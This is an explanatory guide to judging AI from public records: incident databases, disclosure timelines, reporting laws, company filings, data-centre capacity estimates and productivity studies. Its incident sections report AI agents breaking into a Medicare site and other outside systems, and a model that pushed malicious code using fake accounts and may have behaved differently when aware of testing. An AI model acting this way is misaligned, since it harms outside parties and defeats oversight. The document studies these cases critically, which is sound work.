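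The same event can appear in one source and be missing from another. In July 2026, during a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project, but a person rejected the code. The AI Incident Database could list that as a near miss. Under the OECD's definitions, it would probably be a hazard, and it would come before a court only if somebody sued.

### Why is a rising count hard to read?

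Suppose people give AI agents 10 million tasks one year and 30 million the next, and a database lists 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the second. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million tasks to about 6.7. Total harm may still have doubled, which matters to the people harmed and to their insurers. Incident databases record the incidents but not the number of tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the rate from them alone.

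The share of incidents that the database records can change as well. If it recorded one in five incidents in the first year and two in five in the second, there were actually 500 incidents each year, and the rate fell by two-thirds.

Some of the incidents reported in summer 2026 came to light because people went looking for them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

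Anthropic is unusual in having published how many transcripts it searched for incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases and missed a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate is the chance that Claude will break into something during ordinary work, because the first comes from cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off and the second includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model may have had no opportunity to do so. The wider search also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, so it could have missed behaviour that Claude doesn't recognise as a problem.

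### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turns them into a timeline, and Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds dates from the Guardian and OpenAI.

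| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then broke into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security team found the email in a daily check |
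| 15 September | The team confirmed the weakness, and the agency told Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. Some reports say 84 because they use the California date for the breach, 18 June. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for roughly the first 54 days. It then took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later.

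*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI. The complaint is fair, but the three delays had different causes. The first was due to a failure of monitoring, the second to OpenAI's decision to wait, and the third happened inside the government. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. Its email was only five paragraphs long, so it's hard to see why OpenAI couldn't have sent a similar warning in August.

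Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. Marles's account doesn't establish whether Altman knew about it.

The emails are strong evidence of the dates but weaker evidence of the damage. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, and that there was no sign it had reached patient records. This was OpenAI's account of its own logs. Services Australia confirmed that the weakness existed, but that doesn't establish that the agent took nothing else.

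### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 test

AISI caught its own incident much faster. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. After failing by permitted means, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This behaviour began on 25 July. The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped the tests within an hour. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later.

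In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports on both analyses, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares their explanations.

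| Question | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs affected outsiders? | 10 of 122, across seven models | 9 of 43 with Mythos 5 |
| Did the model break out of the test? | No, testers had allowed internet access | No, testers had allowed internet access |
| Did the set-up contribute? | Yes, but some runs with usable instructions also went wrong | Yes, an error made the task very hard or impossible within the rules |
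| Did the model's alignment fail? | Yes | Yes, it was "a serious failure of alignment" |
| Why did newer Claude models attack less? | Better alignment or awareness of the test, and AISI can't tell which | Better training may have contributed |

The sources in the first row don't disagree, because AISI's tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also counted 19 actions within the ten runs. A journalist could accurately describe the same events as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, so anyone comparing totals needs to know what each source counted. Readers also need to know the test conditions behind a rate. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but the task was difficult, its cybersecurity safeguards were off and its instructions were sometimes faulty.

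Both organisations also think the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. Its reasoning had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether an honest mistake could explain the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but an honest mistake is a poor explanation for any of these attacks.

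AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The improvement might not hold outside tests, because newer Claude models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

The two positions are compatible, since training and awareness of the test may both have helped. AISI's position is safer because AISI claims less, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to credit its training. Anthropic's explanation is cited here second-hand, from XenoSpectrum.

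Each organisation admitted something against its own interest. AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) Anthropic had already blamed poor operational security and two flaws in the model's alignment. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, because the teams shared and discussed their findings. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

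### Does publishing make a company look worse?

A company that has published no incidents appears to have a cleaner record than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have both published some. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Anthropic had published its own examples of unintended actions a week earlier, and lists them on its *Alignment* page.

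Suppose two developers each have 20 such cases. One searches all its records, finds 19 and publishes them. The other searches a tenth of its records, finds two and publishes one. The first developer looks 19 times as dangerous, though the only difference is how thoroughly each searched and how much it published. Nineteen published cases are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's agents have misbehaved in the ways described, but almost no evidence that they misbehave more than the agents of a rival that has published fewer cases.

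OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, so in mid-October it might not yet have found many cases from late summer. The cluster of cases in May and June therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem by July.

A company can disclose incidents selectively, publishing those that make its models look impressive and leaving out those that suggest careless management. This worry is more realistic than the idea that the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered about this. A company could gain from such a stunt, but the theory fits the evidence badly because a government institute reported the Mythos 5 case, and the Medicare breach gave the Australian government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

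Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is mostly right about Anthropic's, which nobody had detected at the time. It is less clear for the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and might have gone public. Both writers support a bill in Congress to license independent verifiers, which would address the problem they describe.

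When a company publishes a list of incidents, readers can check whether the company says how many runs it searched, what period they covered, how serious an event had to be to be included, and who noticed each incident first. If outsiders keep finding incidents before the company does, its list is probably far from complete.

### What must developers report?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

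- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

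Goyal and colleagues call this definition narrow, and the Medicare case supports them. An agent broke into a government system in another country, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so California's rule would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. The rule also would not cover Mythos 5's attack on the software project, because the maintainer's refusal prevented the harm.

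In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition is broader than California's because a violation of rights can count even if nobody is injured. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 for some other harms, and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Most near misses would fall outside the Act's definition because it requires harm to have occurred.

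High thresholds can help a small office notice the report that matters, which it might overlook among thousands of trivial ones, and companies can comply more easily with a clear rule. But high thresholds can also exclude near misses, which an industry can learn from before anyone dies. American aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s, and most of what the public learned about rogue agents in 2026 came from events in which no one was hurt.

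Broader reporting requirements wouldn't necessarily give the public more information. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The EU's reports also go to regulators. If an outsider finds nothing about a company in a public database, they can't tell whether the company had no incidents, had none that met the definition, or reported them in confidence.

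## Which public records show spending, revenue and computing capacity?

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish its accounts, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial regulator. Outsiders can also track the construction of large data centres through public records of their permits and power connections, and through satellite photographs.

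### Why trust a filing more than a press statement?

An outside accounting firm audits a company's annual figures by testing them against its records, but quarterly figures usually get only a lighter review. Companies also have a strong legal reason to be accurate. If the document a company files before first selling shares contains a serious misstatement, investors who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Accounting rules define terms such as revenue and net loss, but a company can calculate "annualised revenue" in a press statement however it likes.

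Until a company files publicly, outsiders mostly have leaks and forecasts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, but gave no financial figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The public filing later showed revenue of $11.6 billion, 6% above the forecast, and an operating profit of $974 million, 74% above it. Profit is harder to predict because it is the small difference between revenue and costs, which are both large. If Anthropic's costs that quarter had been 4% higher, its profit would have been over 40% lower.

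AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* treats any figure found only in press reports as unknown, which is stricter than necessary for revenue. It also explains that a company must publish its filing and earlier drafts at least 15 days before presenting the share sale to investors.

Even in a full filing, companies don't have to report what it cost to train a particular model or how much each model earns, and they can redact parts of their contracts. Privately owned companies may file nothing useful. Court exhibits and other companies' filings sometimes fill these gaps. According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, SpaceX disclosed in a filing that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The total could reach $45 billion, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion.

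### Finding and reading a filing

The SEC's free database, EDGAR, lets anyone search by company name. Four types of form are the most useful.

| Form | When a company files it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Before first selling shares to the public | Past finances, ownership and major contracts |
| 10-K | Every year | Audited figures |
| 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters | Recent figures, usually unaudited |
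| 8-K | Within days of a major event | New deals and changes of leadership |

The financial statements are the best place to start, followed by the notes on revenue, debt, commitments and dealings with related companies. The section called "Management's Discussion and Analysis" is helpful, but it is the executives' own account of why the numbers changed. The "Risk Factors" section is easy to misread because lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong. A warning there that a company might lose a big customer is not evidence that the customer is leaving.

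An "/A" after the form's name means the company has amended it. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results, so anyone quoting the filing should give the date of the version they used.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, sets out the main figures.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
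|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than computing under its long-term deals. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

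The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender lends $100 and the shares it could claim are later worth $300, the company may have to record a $200 loss because it now owes something worth $300. No cash leaves the business. Anthropic's charge was large because the company's value had risen so much.

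Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic made a small operating profit over the second and third quarters combined, so most of the remaining $10 billion must have come from the first quarter or from other items outside operations.

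The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charges and share-based pay. By that measure, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it gives them part of the company, so existing owners have good reason to count it as a cost.

News outlets could therefore publish very different headlines that were all accurate. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, emphasised that revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, while Nolan emphasised that quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. A headline that Anthropic "lost $23 billion" is also accurate, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the company had spent $23 billion more than it earned.

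EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic's third-quarter results were unaudited. They are still much better evidence than a leak because the company is legally responsible for them.

### Revenue and annualised revenue

Suppose a young company earns $10 million in its first quarter, then $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. Its revenue for the year is $100 million. If it multiplies the last quarter by four, its annualised revenue is $160 million. Both calculations are correct, but the company has earned only $100 million. To earn $160 million over the next year, it would have to keep selling $40 million a quarter, and a single large order could have inflated the final quarter.

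The gap between annualised and actual revenue is widest at companies that are growing fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualises to about $68 billion, but its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had told investors its annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July, or about $4.2 billion a month. The filing supports that, since revenue from July to September averaged about $5.7 billion a month.

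Anyone comparing two developers should also check how each counts sales made through a partner. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, one developer might report $100 in revenue and another $80. A filing has to explain which method the developer uses.

### Promised, spent and used up

A *purchase commitment* is a signed promise to buy something later. *Capital spending* is money spent on long-lasting things such as buildings and servers. *Depreciation* spreads that cost over the years a company expects to use them. Suppose a company signs a $10 billion contract for servers, then receives and pays for $2 billion of them in the first year. If it expects the servers to last five years, depreciation reduces that year's profit by $400 million. A reporter could describe the expense as $10 billion, $2 billion or $400 million.

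*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which includes $1.3 trillion in future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The July count was $2.4 trillion but left out Oracle, so part of the increase comes from adding that company. Some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, adds that the total leaves out existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's figures for orders date from June.

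The companies also follow different rules. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compared their filings for the quarter that ended on 30 September.

| Company | Purchase commitments | What the company counts | Leases not yet started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Includes open orders, and uses the contractual maximum for long-term supply deals that can vary | $130.5 billion |
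| Meta | $454.5 billion | Only contracts it can't cancel, at the minimum if they can vary | $355.7 billion |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion for property and equipment, $94.8 billion for energy, content and software | Leaves out routine orders it can generally cancel, and uses the minimum if terms can vary | $164.9 billion |

Alphabet's commitments look twice as large as Meta's, but some of the difference comes from counting maximums instead of minimums. The filings don't give enough detail to work out how much.

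Alphabet expects to pay $213.4 billion of its total within 12 months. In the first nine months of 2026, its capital spending was $132.0 billion and its depreciation was $22.0 billion. That difference is why a very profitable company can have negative *free cash flow*, the cash its business brings in minus its capital spending. Most of the cost of this year's servers will reduce profits in later years.

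Plans for a single year are easier to compare. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion, close to the $745 billion Morales (2026) reported in July in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. The cash flow statement in each company's next 10-K will show what it actually spent.

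Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within a year. That is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, so Anthropic needs to keep growing or draw on its reserves. It had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit. EconoTimes reports that the $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments.

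### Checking buyers against sellers

If the big technology companies are spending as much as they report, their suppliers should be reporting huge sales. In November the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which about $108 billion (93%) came from data centres.

The four companies' plans come to about $185 billion a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks make up $26 billion of every $38 billion spent on an AI data centre. If the companies spent all the planned money on such data centres, about $127 billion a quarter would go to servers and networks. Nvidia's sales are similar in size, which makes the spending plans believable.

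The two figures shouldn't match exactly, because Nvidia has many other customers and the four companies also use other chips. A summary dated 4 November in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second.

Adding these numbers would count some money several times. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer pays the $10 billion to a cloud company, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. News stories could report a $10 billion investment, $10 billion in cloud revenue and $8 billion in chip sales, which add up to $28 billion. But the chipmaker put in only $10 billion, and $8 billion of that came back to it as chip sales.

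In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Sales under such deals are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who spend their own earnings, although the chips exist and do useful work. Readers can look for similar arrangements in a filing's notes on investments and related parties. US companies must also disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of revenue, though they needn't name the customer.

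Commitments can overlap in the same way. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, which order equipment partly to serve customers like Anthropic. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to Bloomberg's $3 trillion figure would count some of the same data centres twice.

### Estimating computing capacity from outside

Companies that keep their number of chips secret can't easily hide the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses news reports, permits and satellite images to find data centres. The group looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. It then estimates how much heat the cooling units can remove, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

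At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and measured the fans at 5.5 metres across. From this they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

Permits can also show what a company plans to build. Cleanview, which studied data centres that generate their own power, found that air-quality permits often name the turbine models and capacities that press releases omit. Permits for backup generators roughly indicate a site's size, although at some of the largest sites the generators' capacity is far below the site's power use. Requests for a grid connection are less reliable, because a developer may apply in several places and build in only one.

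Suppose a permit shows that a site can draw 300 megawatts. Some of that goes on cooling and electrical losses. For large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI normally assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times what its computing equipment uses:

300 megawatts ÷ 1.2 = 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site can run

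250,000 ÷ 1.4 = about 179,000 chips

Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates of computing power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For this example, that gives a range of about 128,000 to 250,000 chips. Errors may be slightly larger than stated, because Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the same cases it used to check the model.

The type of chip adds further uncertainty. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for the other equipment, a factor based on the specifications of one Nvidia system. A chip rated at 1 kilowatt would need 1.74 kilowatts, so the same site could run only about 144,000 of them. Newer chips may each do more work, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean less computing capacity.

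A second source is useful for checking an estimate. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

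The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* criticizes Epoch AI's published method for not explaining in detail how to analyse the images. Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic more easily than they can identify the equipment. Equipment is particularly difficult to identify at standard Amazon buildings because their cooling fans aren't visible from above.

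These estimates measure a site's computing capacity, not how much of that capacity is in use or who uses it. Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so a company that seems to have few data centres may have others that Epoch AI hasn't found. The method is especially useful for companies that disclose little. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

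### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Developers publish what they charge per million tokens, and web archives often preserve old price lists. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A model priced at $10 per million tokens costs 20 cents for a task that takes it 20,000 tokens, while one priced at $50 costs 15 cents if it needs only 3,000.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) instead tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Across five benchmarks described in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

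The rate varied by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It also slowed with time, from 75-fold a year when a score was first achieved to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024. After two years, work that cost $100 would cost 17 cents at the first rate and $9.59 at the second. A 13-fold fall is a reasonable budgeting assumption only for a business whose work resembles the tests.

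Customers' bills don't have to fall that fast either, because many people move to better models instead of buying the old performance for less. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which is only about 3% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The figure doesn't include savings by customers who switched to a cheaper model.

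In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr objected that investors may be subsidising low prices. Anthropic's accounts suggest that subsidies explain little of the fall in its own prices. Its third-quarter operating loss was about 3% of revenue, so slightly higher prices would have covered the loss if customers had kept buying as much. Other developers may lose far more on each sale.

### Lobbying records and job advertisements

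Organisations that lobby the US federal government above certain spending thresholds must file quarterly reports, which anyone can search on congressional websites. The reports give the total spent and list the issues and often the bills involved, but they don't have to state whether the organisation supported or opposed a bill. The totals exclude state lobbying and most political advertising, and for a company like Amazon they include lobbying on subjects unrelated to AI. If a company hires a lobbying firm, both may report the same payment, so adding their totals can count it twice.

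Job advertisements can reveal a plan before a company announces it. Ten advertisements for power engineers in one town may point to a new data centre. But one advertisement can cover twenty jobs, several can cover the same job, and some stay online after the company has filled the job or dropped the plan, so the number of advertisements is a poor measure of how many people a company has hired. A reader who saves dated copies can see which roles appear and disappear, then look for a permit or filing that confirms the plan.

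## How can AI use and its effect on work be measured from outside?

Spending records show how much companies invest in AI, but not how many people use it or whether it helps them get more done. To measure use and productivity, outsiders rely on surveys, payment and traffic data, and studies of people at work.

### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of them used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Businesses have recently predicted their AI use well. According to TechInformed, a government paper found that over 20% expected in late 2025 to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026.

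Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that the Census Bureau asks about use "in the last two weeks". Until November 2025, it asked only about use in "producing goods or services". It now asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Suppose a bakery used a chatbot last week to write a job advertisement. It would answer no to the old question but yes to the new one. If it wrote the advertisement months ago and hasn't used AI since, it would answer no to both, but yes to a pollster who asked whether it had *ever* used AI.

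The reported rate rose from around 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% at the end of the year, but the wording of the question also changed. Poleg, who charts the series on a personal site, warns against treating the jump as pure growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that use grew by 68% in the year to September under the old question. At that pace, 9% in June would have become about 12% by December, so as a rough estimate, the new wording may account for six of the nine extra points.

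A survey's adoption rate also depends on whether it counts businesses or workers. Suppose four firms have 10 employees each and a fifth has 60. If only the largest uses AI, the adoption rate among firms is 20%, but that firm employs 60% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

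About 41% of individuals surveyed in November 2025 were using generative AI for work, according to Allen. That is more than 32%, even though not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it. Some people probably use chatbots at work without their employer counting or knowing about it. The surveys also cover different groups, since the Census Bureau leaves out farms and businesses with no employees.

Other sources record what people do instead of what they remember, but each covers only part of it.

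| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Businesses that pay for an AI service | Free use, and AI built into other software |
| Web traffic | Visits to a chatbot's website | Phone apps and the API |
| Developers' usage reports | Active users, as the developer defines them | How much each person uses the product, and for what |
| Traces in public code | Changes that an AI tool has signed | Private code, and AI work that people submit under their own names |

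A card company has data only on its own customers, which may be younger or more technical than the average business. One person can also make many website visits or hold several accounts. Revenue is another sign of demand, but a few heavy users can produce much of it.

Estimates of AI use based on traces in code can be far too low. *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026) describes Khosravani and Mockus's census of over 180 million code projects. Many studies look for the official accounts that AI tools use, but that method found only 3.3% of the changes the census traced to Claude Code.

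### Asking people whether AI saves them time

The easiest way to study productivity is to ask workers about it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some minor tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might spend ten minutes using AI to build an interactive chart that they might never have built when it took a day.

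Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work by two, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail also rested largely on what people told researchers.

Logged output, such as the number of tasks finished, doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and they may start using it just as they get busy. A randomised trial addresses both problems by assigning AI use at random to people or tasks, so that the groups with and without AI should, on average, be alike in everything else.

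### METR's trial and its sequel

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

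The size of the slowdown was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much.

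METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). For ten of the original programmers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR regards these numbers as unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger.

The problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them unaided. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

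Suppose a programmer has three jobs like that, and seven others that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. All ten would take 74 hours by hand and 19.3 with AI, a saving of 74%. If the programmer submits only the seven small jobs, the trial will show a saving of 5%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for tasks people leave out.

### Twice the code, but how much more software?

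*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they produced (proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to a product). Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

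AI may not have caused all of that increase. He et al. compared the change in each developer's pull requests after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. Without AI, the developer would probably have reached 24 too, so the effect of AI is 36 ÷ 24, or 1.5 times. The researchers' main estimate was 1.46 times. The true effect could be higher, because AI tools such as automated reviewers may also have caused some of the rise that everyone shared.

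Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and gradual damage to the code might not lead to reversals. The company had also set no limit on spending on AI tools, so most employers would probably see a smaller effect.

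Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people from a year earlier, when fewer developers had access to them. The effect of adopting the tools was largest for writing code and shrank at stages closer to finished software.

| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
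|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 for commits is the "180% increase" in many headlines. It is an average of each person's percentage change, which gives beginners and heavy users equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%.

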